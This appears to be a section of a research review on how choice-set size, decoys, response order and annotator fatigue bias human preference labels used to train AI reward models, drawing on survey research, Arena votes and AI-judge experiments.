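By this calculation, the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine are worth about 12 separate comparisons. A developer learns less per response read when annotators pick only a favourite from four than when they judge pairs, even if the larger set adds no noise. Sets of four may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as including responses with more varied values. The calculation assumes that annotators read each response once, but anyone who ranks nine long responses will have to reread some of them.

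### Are lower ranks less reliable?

The table also assumes that people decide between eighth and ninth place as carefully as they choose a winner. In 1982 the marketing researchers Chapman and Staelin showed how to break a ranking into successive choices of the best remaining option, but warned that the later choices might be less reliable. They proposed adding ranks one at a time and stopping when the new choices no longer fitted the earlier ones.

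Researchers who compare ranks in this way check whether people become more careless or change their method further down the ranking. Suppose that people's first choices imply that an hour of travel is as bad as paying $10. If they only become more careless, the estimated weights on time and money shrink together, so an hour is still worth $10, but the lower ranks are less informative. If they change their method, for instance by putting the most expensive option last, the ratio of the weights changes too, and the lower ranks become a misleading measure of what people value.

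Hausman and Ruud found in 1987 that the estimated weights shrank at lower ranks, as they would if noise increased, and proposed a model that lets the noise differ from rank to rank. But in 1992, Ben-Akiva and colleagues found that choices at different ranks in their data were inconsistent with one another even after they allowed for different amounts of noise, so pooling all the ranks could bias the results.

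Yan and Yoo pointed out in 2014 that estimated weights may shrink down a ranking because of the statistical model rather than the people. The Plackett-Luce model treats second place as a new choice among the remaining options, which is right only if the noise follows the double exponential distribution. If the noise follows another distribution, the estimated weights can change from rank to rank even when a person ranks every option with the same care. Shrinking weights alone are therefore weak evidence that annotators get tired or bored halfway down a list.

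The effect on preference data depends on how a developer uses the ranking. In a ranking of nine, the bottom five responses produce 10 of the 36 pairs. If annotators order those five carelessly, the 10 pairs are mostly noise, but the 26 pairs that involve one of the top four remain correct. A developer who gives all 36 pairs equal weight trains the reward model on the noisy pairs as much as on the rest. Dropping the noisy pairs would do little harm if the reward model only has to recognise excellent answers, but more if it also has to tell a poor answer from a terrible one.

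### Decoys with numbers and decoys without

Changing which options are in a set, while keeping their number the same, can bias choices systematically as well as add noise. In 1982 Huber, Payne and Puto gave students choices among products such as beers, each described by two attributes like price and a quality rating. They then added a decoy that one of the options clearly beat, and that option usually gained share. This was the first demonstration of the attraction effect.

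Dozens of experiments reproduced the attraction effect, mostly with similar tables of numbers. In 2014 Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported a long series of experiments with more natural options. People tasted drinks instead of reading scores for them, or judged a hotel room from a photograph with the price beside it. The effect typically disappeared, even when people could see or taste only one of the attributes. In the same issue of the *Journal of Marketing Research*, Yang and Lynn described 91 attempts to produce the effect, only 11 of which gave a reliable result. The effect was especially hard to produce with pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions.

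Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people have no strong prior preference between the two main options and notice that one of them beats the decoy. Photographs can violate both conditions, since a viewer may already like one room more or may not see that another is slightly worse. Simonson, who had helped develop the theory of context effects, argued separately that failing to find the effect in such cases doesn't refute the theory.

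According to the replies, the attraction effect exists, but only under limited conditions. If it depends on weak preferences and an obvious comparison, it should be rare when people judge a whole object instead of a row of figures. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett tested this in 2021 with films, which people know and judge as wholes, and found no attraction effect.

An AI response is more like a film than a beer with a quality rating, but annotators can sometimes see at once that one response is worse than another. If a model writes two nearly identical answers and one leaves out a step, the difference is as clear as it would be in a table. Annotators can't compare two answers this directly when the answers have different structures and different mistakes.

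### Decoys among documents

The experiment closest to preference labelling used search results. Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, asked online workers to rank three documents by relevance to a topic. Experts had already judged the documents, which were web pages, news reports and medical articles. Each set contained a relevant document A and a non-relevant document B. The third document was either C, which resembled B but matched the topic less well, or D, a non-relevant document that resembled neither A nor B. The documents appeared in random order.

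Workers ranked B first 12% of the time when the third document was D, and 35% of the time when it was C. This is the opposite of the similarity effect, under which a near-copy like C should have taken votes away from B. The increase is large for an irrelevant option to cause, and it led workers to the wrong answer.

The experiment doesn't show why this happened. Workers may have thought better of B because it beat C, as in the usual account of decoys. Or they may have inferred from two documents on the same theme that the topic was about that theme, which would be reasonable even though the evidence was misleading. The same could easily happen with AI responses. If two of four answers to a factual question give the same wrong date, an annotator who doesn't know the date may trust it because it appears twice. Eickhoff also had no condition with A and B alone, so the result can't show whether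 C raised B's share or D lowered it, relative to that pair.

In a larger comparison on the same task, labels from sets with a decoy matched the experts' judgments 71% of the time, compared with 79% for an ordinary procedure. The drop was statistically significant in five of the nine topic collections and absent in at least one. The comparison does not isolate the decoy's effect, because workers in the ordinary procedure judged one document at a time as relevant or not, instead of ranking three.

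Decoys can also affect judgments of credibility. Liu and He (2024) had online workers and language models assess medical information about COVID-19, some of it false, and found a decoy effect in both groups. The effect was more prevalent among the models, so replacing annotators with an AI judge may not remove the problem. The workers rated credibility, which suggests that a decoy can matter even when people aren't asked to rank the options.

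Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for decoys in records of ordinary searches, using three sets of logs from Chinese laboratory studies with 841 search sessions in total. They counted a result as having a decoy if a similar but much less relevant result appeared within five places of it, and compared it with similar results that had no decoy nearby. The table shows how often people clicked on each kind. The last column gives the change in the odds of a click, adjusted for the result's rank, the task and the user.

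| Logs | Clicked, with decoy | Clicked, without decoy | Adjusted change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| THUIR2016 | 13.9% | 13.9% | × 1.4 |
| THU-KDD | 22.7% | 20.7% | × 1.2 |
| THUIR2018 | 30.6% | 17.5% | × 2.4 |

The unadjusted difference was statistically reliable only in THUIR2018, the smallest dataset, but the adjusted difference was reliable in all three. Results with decoys also had higher usefulness scores. This partly reflects the difference in clicks, because Chen and colleagues scored every unclicked result as zero.

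A more serious weakness is that the analysis did not adjust for relevance. A result counted as having a decoy only if it was at least two grades more relevant than its neighbour, so the least relevant results could never qualify. The comparison results could be up to two grades more or less relevant than the ones they were matched with. People may therefore have clicked more on results with decoys simply because those results were better. The decoys were not assigned at random, so the logs are weaker evidence than either of the experiments.

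### Prose responses without listed attributes

Nobody can list the attributes of an essay the way researchers can list those in a stated-choice table. A response of 1,700 characters may differ from another in accuracy, tone, structure, length and dozens of claims. If each extra attribute adds noise, as the Chilean experiment suggests, long responses should produce noisier labels than short ones, even when people compare only two at a time. The best number of responses to show would also depend on their length. Four one-line jokes might be no harder to compare than four routes to work, but four long pieces of code could be well past the point where noise starts to rise.

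A larger set can also increase bias. In *Quantifying the impact of cognitive biases in question answering systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018), people choosing the best of several written answers to a question strongly favoured those near the top of the list, and more so when they had more answers to process. This agrees with the pattern on Californian ballots, although these participants, unlike the voters, had the full text of every option in front of them. A noise estimate from a stated-choice experiment would miss this bias if the experiment always listed the options in the same order.

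Pairs have a clear advantage in composition because a set of two has no room for a decoy. In larger sets, the risk depends on where the responses come from. Responses from different models should resemble each other closely only fairly rarely. If one model supplies two of the four responses, its weaker response may act as a decoy for its stronger one, giving the model an advantage unrelated to the quality of its best answer. The model might equally lose votes because its supporters split between the two responses. Shuffling the order would not correct either error.

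Developers could measure which error is larger by adapting Eickhoff's design. Annotators would judge the same two responses as a pair, with a weaker near-copy of one added, and with an unrelated response of the same quality as the near-copy added. Comparing the two larger sets would isolate the effect of resemblance, and comparing both with the pair would show the effect of simply adding a third response.

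## Studies that follow people through a long session

An annotator on a paid project may judge hundreds of choice sets, and the last judgments may differ from the first even if every set is the same size and properly shuffled. Researchers have tracked such changes over long questionnaires, repeated choices and batches of tweets. Most of the declines they found are small, but few of the studies could separate the effects of tiredness from other changes, and hardly any involved preference labels.

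### Learning, fatigue and drift

At least three things can change as a session goes on. People learn the task, so they find the relevant parts of a response sooner and apply the guidelines more consistently. They also get tired or bored, so they read less and take more shortcuts. And their standards can drift, as when someone who has read fifty poor answers starts to call a mediocre one good. With drift, the same label means something different late in the session than it did early on, even if the labels get no noisier.

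These changes can cancel each other out. If learning raises an annotator's accuracy by five points over a morning and fatigue lowers it by five, accuracy stays the same. Speed doesn't help tell them apart, because people work faster both when they know the task well and when they have stopped caring.

A better design shows everyone the same items, draws a fresh random order for each person, and repeats some items without warning. Each item then comes early for some people and late for others, so a difference between early and late labels can't come from the items. If fatigue dominates, people contradict themselves on repeated items more often when both showings fall late in the session than when both fall early. If learning dominates, they do so less often. Drift appears as changes mostly in one direction. For example, if an annotator changes 20 yes-or-no labels between an early showing and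 a late one, ten changes each way would suggest noise, while 18 changes from "no" to "yes" and two the other way would suggest drift. Breaks help separate learning from fatigue, since rest should relieve tiredness without undoing learning.

Some kinds of drift hardly affect preference labels. An annotator who becomes stricter marks both responses down, which changes slider ratings like those in PRISM but not the choice between the two. A shift in priorities is more serious, because an annotator who cares about accuracy in the morning and mostly about length by the afternoon will choose different responses.

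### Long questionnaires and repeated choices

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and put its blocks of questions in random order. 75% of those told 10 minutes started the survey, and the share fell as the stated time increased. Later in the survey, participants answered faster, wrote less in reply to open questions, and gave more uniform answers to questions arranged in a grid. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) note that these participants also skipped more questions near the end.

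The extra speed could come from learning, but the shorter and more uniform answers look more like reduced effort. The ratings that often accompany preference labels may have the same problem, because annotators who score every response for helpfulness, correctness and verbosity are filling in something much like a grid.

Stated-choice experiments, such as those on travel routes, measure something closer to preference labels. Researchers multiply every score gap by a *scale* α, which they estimate separately for each choice in the sequence. A lower α means noisier choices. With a score gap of 1, people choose the higher-scoring option 73% of the time if α is 1 and 62% if α is 0.5.

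In 1994 Bradley and Daly found that α fell significantly over a series of up to 16 choices between two options. Researchers cited this result for years as a reason to keep surveys short, though it came from a single dataset. *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012) repeated the analysis on five transport surveys from four countries, in which about 7,200 people made between eight and 16 choices each. Each person saw the choices in a separately randomized order, which may not have been true of many earlier studies. None of the surveys showed a clear downward trend in α, and in a few samples it seemed to rise. Letting α vary barely changed the estimates of how much people would pay to save time.

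Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, studied choices between high-speed internet services. People who answered by mail stayed consistent throughout, while the quality of online answers declined. Perhaps this is because people can put a paper form aside when they get tired but tend to finish an online survey in one go. The online format can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hess and colleagues also analysed online surveys and found no decline.

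The earlier experiments they review had equally mixed results. Some showed no change over eight or nine choices, and one with 12 choices showed noisier answers in the second half. In others, including the Chilean experiment that varied the number of alternatives, people became more consistent over the first six to nine choices and less consistent afterwards. Consistency also rose and then fell in an experiment with 96 choices per person.

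The most useful result for preference labels came from Denmark, where 2,197 people chose between two unnamed trips that differed only in time and cost. On the first choice, people strongly tended to pick the left-hand trip. Among non-commuters, this bias was so strong that travel time had no statistically detectable effect on the first choice. The bias then dropped quickly. α was highest on the first choice and fell sharply on the next, so a developer who looked only at α would have missed that people were consistent at the start because they kept picking the left-hand trip.

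In Gallup's telephone polls, by contrast, order effects grew as the interview went on. One possible reason is that the questions in a poll keep changing, while a choice experiment repeats a format that people can learn. Annotation also repeats its format, so position effects may be strongest in an annotator's first few sets. A project could guard against this by discarding the labels from those sets.

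Political scientists have tested longer series using *conjoint experiments*, in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, described in a table of randomly varied attributes. In 2018 Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto had online participants complete up to 30 of these choices. Satisficing increased slightly but detectably, and they concluded that researchers could ask for dozens of choices without a substantial loss of quality. In 2021 the same team added varying numbers of filler attributes to descriptions of Senate candidates and hotel rooms. The estimated effects of the main attributes stayed fairly stable, and satisficing again increased only modestly.

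These numbers are encouraging, but a table of attributes takes little reading. Thirty pairs of responses as long as those in HelpSteer3-Preference contain about 100,000 characters of prose, and no conjoint study tested close to that much reading.

### Fifty tweets in a fixed order

Labelling tweets is closer to preference annotation. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) analysed labels from 908 Americans who judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The team divided 3,000 tweets at random into batches of 50, and each person judged one batch. Annotators were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the fiftieth tweet hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

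The arrangement of the two questions varied between annotators. The dataset's card, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, describes the arrangements. The table shows the change from the first tweet to the fiftieth in percentage points, calculated from the published slopes. Asterisks mark the statistically reliable declines.

| Arrangement of the questions | Change in "hateful" | Change in "offensive" |
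|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | −1.9 | −5.9* |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | −1.5 | −5.3* |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | −3.4* | −6.8* |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | −5.8* | −3.2 |

Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may be the main cause, since no account based on context explains why some arrangements show a decline and others don't. Fatigue doesn't explain the pattern well either. If people were tiring, their answers should change most on a repeat pass through the 50 tweets. The decline in "hateful" labels was larger on a repeat pass than on an initial one (5.8 points against 1.5), but the decline in "offensive" labels was smaller (0.8 against 3.2).

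The design can't fully separate the effect of a tweet's position from differences between the tweets, because the software drew one random order per batch and showed it to all 15 people who judged that batch. Comparing early labels with late ones therefore means comparing different tweets, with only 60 at each position. Random assignment should make the early and late tweets similar, but some difference will remain by chance, and adding annotators would not remove it. The five arrangements also don't count as five separate tests, because they all used the same tweets in the same order.

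The fixed order also makes the result less certain than the published standard errors imply. They are about the size expected from 44,550 independent labels, but labels of the same tweet tend to agree and all come from the same position. If two labels of the same tweet had a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The decline in "hateful" would then be 1.7 standard errors from zero, which chance could easily produce, and the decline in "offensive" would be about 2.5.

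Even if the decline is real, its cause is unclear. Tired annotators may have clicked "no" because it took less thought. Annotators may also have grown used to abuse (drift) or come to understand the definition of hate speech better (learning). A mild tweet might also look milder after a vicious one, but every annotator saw the same tweet before it, so nobody can check how people would have judged it after a different one. Beck and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and recommend random ordering, which would have been very easy to do separately for each annotator.

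### When one label affects the next

Sequence effects can also occur between consecutive items. In 2017 Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn looked for this in three crowdsourced datasets by measuring *autocorrelation*, the degree to which an annotator's label for one item predicts their label for the next. They found clear dependence, and it could run in either direction. Annotators could become more or less likely to repeat the label they had just given, and a poor item could raise or lower the next item's score.

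These influences largely average out when each annotator sees a different order, because they affect different items. When everyone sees the same order, the same items are biased in the same way each time, and this partly explains why the annotators agree. In preference labelling, someone who has chosen the left-hand response four times in a row may feel that the right is due. Randomizing which side each model's response appears on keeps this tendency from favouring any model, but the tendency still adds noise.

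Long runs of one label can also be a sign of inattention. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. The students' chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, while their average run of identical labels lengthened from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. The trend was clearest for two of the students, who also produced more runs of five or more in the later batches. The researchers interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling without paying attention.

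The run lengths are weaker evidence than they seem. In the final dataset, about 15% of tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. An attentive person labelling tweets with that mix in random order would produce runs averaging 1.6. Runs could therefore lengthen because a later batch contained more negative tweets, or because a student came to favour one label. The batches held different tweets and the students never judged the same one twice, so the data can't separate these possibilities.

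The researchers could infer little about quality from speed. The students' typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine, but most of the drop came early, while agreement was still high. Learning would explain that early drop. The students also spent about as long on the tweets they agreed about as on the others.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labelled a tweet. When all three did so within a minute, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when more than a day passed. Drifting standards could explain this gap, but so could anything else that changed over the project, because the later batches had longer delays and lower agreement. The steepest drop in agreement, from 0.82 to 0.64, coincided with tests and deadlines at the students' university. The 0.98 is also remarkably high for a task in which "negative"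 and "neutral" are easy to confuse. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but three students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may well have been in the same room, where they could have discussed their labels.

### Repeated judgments of AI responses

No published study appears to have used the full design, with fresh random orders and hidden repeats, to measure fatigue in people who compare AI responses. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a small study of an overused rhetorical contrast in research papers, used random order and hidden repeats for a different labelling task. Its two annotators each had 80 hidden repeats, and gave the same label again on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise. The other called more of the examples from 2026 papers annoying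 in the second batch than in the first (10.0% against 5.6%), but the rate was flat within each batch. The annotators labelled the batches on different days, so that person's standards seem to have changed between sessions rather than during them.

Repeated judgments of AI responses mostly show how noisy the labels are to begin with. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. This is the rate we would expect if people go against their own settled preference one time in five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Slight preferences were the least stable, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where one response was originally labeled "much better".

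Anyone trying to detect fatigue has to distinguish it from this noise. Suppose that late in a session people go against their own preference one time in four instead of one in five. Agreement between two late showings of the same comparison would fall only from 68% to 62.5%, and reliably detecting such a small drop would take over a thousand repeats at each end of the session.

Ghafouri and colleagues found unplanned repeats in PRISM, where some participants rated the same model's identical response to an identical prompt more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference to express. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the count doesn't show how common the problem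 is. They also didn't test whether it grew worse during the session.

Judgments can be much more consistent when the question is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then saw some pairs again after a long delay with the responses swapped. Their ratings barely changed. The swap makes this consistency more convincing, but if the ratings had changed, it would have been hard to tell whether the delay or the new order was responsible. A preference study should repeat some pairs in the original order and some in reverse.

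Many projects only track how long annotators take. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories, and the researchers plotted the time per pair to watch for fatigue. The typical pair took 5.2 minutes, so at that pace each person would need more than five hours. The researchers kept the data of one unusually quick annotator partly because that person's pace stayed steady. Annotators who keep a steady pace aren't rushing toward the end, but they may still be gradually losing interest.

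Records of what annotators read would be more informative. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that blurred prompts and responses so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The 300 annotators each judged ten pairs, in an order randomised for each person. They skipped more words toward the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected. Yet annotators who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed (58% and 57%), and slower reading went with slightly more disagreement. So even a drop in reading late in a session would not prove that the labels had become worse. The paper analyses reading within each comparison and does not report how it changed from the first pair to the tenth. The data could be used to check this, though ten pairs make a short session.

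One study reports fatigue in preference labelling directly. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compares ordinary two-way choices and five-point ratings with a format that also lets annotators record hesitation. Quality reportedly fell less over long sessions in the new format, and each example took 38 seconds, compared with 45 for a two-way choice. But each format had its own group of only five annotators, so one careless or unusually diligent person could account for the difference. It is also surprising that people worked faster when they had more to record.

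Researchers currently do more to prevent fatigue than to measure it. For *SIPO* (2025), a project on image generators, annotators compared 200 pairs of images and could take breaks whenever they liked. The team randomized the order separately for each group of annotators, which is better than using one order for everyone. But everyone in a group saw the same pairs last, so fatigue would have affected the same comparisons for all of them.

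### The rater-state hypothesis

If annotators tire at different times and on different items, much of the error this adds to their labels is random. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, raise the possibility that shared working conditions bias many annotators in the same direction. They suggest that people under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. A chatbot trained on their labels would then learn to respond that way.

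This is a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who screen violent or abusive material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of such a change in people who give preference labels. They say it could happen if workers move between moderation and preference labelling, or if the prompts in a preference task are distressing.

Even a modest shift could matter. Suppose that annotators give a fraction f of the labels under strain, and that strain raises the chance of choosing the more comforting response by δ. The overall share of choices for that response rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.12 in a Bradley-Terry model. Training can enlarge the effect. In the idealized case, it multiplies the odds of the comforting response by e^(0.12/λ),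 where λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting behaviour. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured f or δ.

Shared conditions also reduce the independent information in the labels. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments provide about as much information as those of 48 independent people. This correlation makes the three-point shift harder to estimate but doesn't cause it. The shift would remain even if the annotators' states were independent, and ordinary agreement checks would not reveal it.

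Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit that outsiders could carry out. Auditors would give a chatbot 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and strongly its responses validate the user's feelings. The authors would pilot the measures on three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. Strong validation limited to distressing prompts would fit the hypothesis, but a company could also produce this pattern by deliberately training its chatbot to be warm with distressed users. The authors accept that the pilot can test their measures but can't show what caused the behaviour.

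The prediction most relevant to annotators is that they will favor validating responses more as they see more disturbing material. Testing it requires private records of who labelled what and when. A company with these records could check whether labels drift within shifts, after accounting for changes in prompts, models and guidelines. Stable labels would count against the hypothesis. The company could also show annotators the same neutral pairs before and after disturbing batches, and randomly assign some annotators fewer disturbing prompts. That would test the effect of exposure without giving anyone more of the material than the job already involves.

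## Audits of AI preference datasets

Companies keep their shift records private, but researchers have published millions of preference labels that anyone can search for signs of bias. Such audits cost little and involve people judging real AI responses. However, most projects didn't vary the order or make-up of the choice sets to measure an effect, so a pattern in the labels usually has more than one explanation.

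### Second responses in HelpSteer2-Preference

The clearest published count of how often annotators prefer each position covers HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. In the rest, the annotators' scores averaged about zero. Excluding those tasks, Response 2 won 53.3% of the time. Chance would almost never produce a lean this large across the roughly 7,100 tasks that had a winner.

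If position explains all of the preference for Response 2, the position bias is about 0.13 on the log-odds scale. Wang and colleagues also suggest that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often, in which case the bias is smaller. A bias of 0.13 is close to the one that produces a five-point advantage on a ballot and far below the one for identical wines, though both of those favored the first option.

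The 0.13 figure describes the average task, and the slot bonus behind it could be larger. Position rarely changes the winner when one response is much better, so it takes a larger bonus to produce the same lean in a dataset full of lopsided pairs. If the two scores always differed by 2 and the better response came second in half the pairs, the bonus would have to be 0.31. A smaller bonus is enough when each label combines several annotators' choices, because a majority vote exaggerates a small lean. If two responses are equally good and each annotator picks the second 52.2% of the time, a majority of three picks it 53.3% of the time.

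Most of the imbalance comes from weak preferences. Annotators rated Response 2 "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 "slightly better" in 14.8%, a gap that accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. Stronger preferences were split nearly evenly, with 23.1% for Response 2 and 21.7% for Response 1. The task did not allow ties, and this is the pattern to expect if annotators who couldn't decide leaned toward the response they had just read. If stronger models had supplied Response 2 more often, the stronger preferences would probably have leaned toward it too.

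The ban on ties can't be the whole explanation, though. Annotators could give both responses the same helpfulness score, yet Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and Response 1 in 33.9%. These scores are not an independent check on the cause, because annotators gave them during the same task, just before stating their preference. A better check would use the same two models throughout and compare tasks where one model's response came first with tasks where it came second.

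*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,205 comparisons in seven languages, shows a larger lean in the opposite direction. Annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair. When they didn't call a tie, they preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgments on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality, or about 0.3 to 0.6 on the log-odds scale. Differences between the models may again explain this. The team paired responses from five models in every combination. If software builds such pairs from a fixed list, the first model is always A and the last is always B, so a strong model near the top would produce the same lean.

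In a small sample, shuffling can still leave the correct answer in one position more often than the other. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence, randomized the order of two persuaders, but the correct answer happened to come second in most of the items given to people. An accurate annotator would therefore have chosen the second persuader more often even without position bias. The researchers warn readers about this.

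### No published count for Arena or PRISM

Arena has far more votes than any other public source, but no one appears to have published how often the left-hand response wins. The log Arena released in 2024 contains more than 1.1 million votes that were not ties, enough to estimate that share to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The public files list a first and a second model for each vote, so the share would be easy to calculate if that order matches the left-to-right order on screen.

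PRISM also appears to have no published average rating by screen position. Calculating one from the ratings would be safer than counting winners, because two or more responses tied for the top rating on 482 of the 7,990 opening screens that Bakshi and colleagues analysed. Their main analysis gave those ties to the first slot, which was harmless for their purpose but would create a false primacy effect in a count of wins. They also estimated a lapse rate of 12% for PRISM, meaning that about one choice in eight seemed to ignore the responses' content, but that rate alone does not show whether those choices favoured any slot.

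In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined 27,734 comparisons from Arena, PRISM and the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released. People preferred the second response about 50% of the time. This figure can't show whether the order of the responses biased the votes, because the researchers assigned the labels A and B at random after people had voted. The share would have been about 50% even if every voter had always clicked on the left.

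A useful audit needs a record of the order in which annotators saw the options. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded this order for 11,604 votes by 1,642 programmers, who saw two code suggestions, one above the other. The software randomized the order and logged which model was on top. The effect of position would still be mixed with the effect of effort, because programmers pressed one key to accept the top suggestion and two to accept the bottom one.

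### Votes between related models

It is easier to audit which models are in a pair than the order they appear in, because every Arena vote names both models. Choice theory predicts that people separate near-copies more decisively than a single score per model allows. Bakshi and colleagues tested this prediction on 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at the votes, they sorted the pairs into four groups: versions of one model, sizes of one generation, other models from the same company, and unrelated models.

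They then added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k × (s_i − s_j)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A larger k means votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. The table shows the estimates for related models, excluding ties. The last column comes from a smaller set of votes on newer models.

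| Relation | Model pairs, 2023–24 | k, 2023–24 | 95% interval | k, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same company, other generation | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 | 1.17 |

Based on their results against other models, for example, the large version of Llama 3 should beat the small one 60.3% of the time, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 direct votes between them. If the noise in people's judgments follows Thurstone's normal model and is independent for unrelated AI models, a k of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between the noise for two versions of the same model.

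The 2025 estimates are less certain because that release has a thirteenth as many votes. Together they differ reliably from 1, but the interval for each relation reaches or nearly reaches 1 when the researchers apply the main analysis's minimum number of votes per pair.

The pattern also appears without the multiplier. For each pair of models, Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct votes with the result implied by the two models' records against shared opponents. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds were 0.99 times the implied ones, close to the ratio of 1 that Bradley-Terry predicts. The ratio was 1.28 for two versions of a model, 1.23 for two sizes of a model, and 1.10 for two models from the same company.

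Timing does not seem to explain the effect, even though Arena shows new models heavily at launch and often against their predecessors. The effect remained when the researchers gave every model a separate score for each week, and unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a k of 0.99. The effect also remained when the researchers allowed scores to differ across 20 topics.

How ties are counted matters more. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models, so people tended either to see no difference or to agree on which was better. Counting ties as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The tie rule changes the size of the effect, especially for versions, but not its direction.

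The reason for the effect is less clear. Related models write alike, and in the 2025 data similar wording predicted decisive votes so well that also knowing whether the models were related added almost nothing. In the 2024 data, knowing this still helped. In both datasets, similar meaning mattered less than similar wording or formatting. This fits the idea that people compare near-copies on the few points where they differ. But voters also have different tastes, and two related models may please or annoy the same voters. Arena's data can't distinguish this explanation from a change in how one person compares two similar answers.

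It is also uncertain whether the effect carries over to reward models, which often learn from two responses by the same model to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues looked for it in 177,467 human comparisons, released by OpenAI in 2020, of text summaries. Pairs from the same model had a k of 1.17. But when the researchers analysed the training and test data separately, k was 1.02 and 1.08, and neither differed reliably from 1. They call the analysis inconclusive.

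### Adding a third answer

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't be used to test whether a near-copy takes votes mainly from the answer it resembles, as a second bus takes riders mainly from the first. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with AI judges, whose choice sets they could control. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 prompts from Arena, and four judges from different companies picked the best of two or three answers. The judges saw the answers in every position equally often and made 138,400 judgments.

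In a typical comparison, the judge chose among a model S, its sibling, and an outsider T in one set. In the other set, an unrelated model of about the same strength replaced the sibling. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of T against S should be the same in both sets. With the sibling present, they were about 10% higher (a log-odds shift of 0.10, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.16). A shift of this size would raise T's share of the votes for S or T from 50% to 52.5%. The shift was in the predicted direction for all four judges on average, and in 51 of the 64 combinations of judge and models.

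Part of this shift may come from pooling votes across different prompts. Suppose the judge obeys Luce's axiom exactly on every prompt. S and its sibling are each worth four times as much as T on half the prompts and a quarter as much on the other half, while the unrelated model is always worth the same as T. With the sibling in the set, S gets 31% of all votes and T gets 39%. With the unrelated model in its place, S gets 39% and T gets 31%. The overall odds between S and T reverse, although they stay the same on every individual prompt, because the sibling competes hardest on the prompts where S does well.

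When the researchers compared the odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two of the judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed a clear shift of 0.12, while the other two showed none. A leaderboard adds up votes from many prompts, but a reward model learns from responses to the same prompt, so the weak within-prompt result is more relevant to preference labels.

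Claude Haiku 5.5 behaved differently when the sibling was a different size. The larger sibling then gained votes from the outsider, as it would with a decoy. The fitted nested logit parameter was outside the range consistent with people or judges picking the option they like most.

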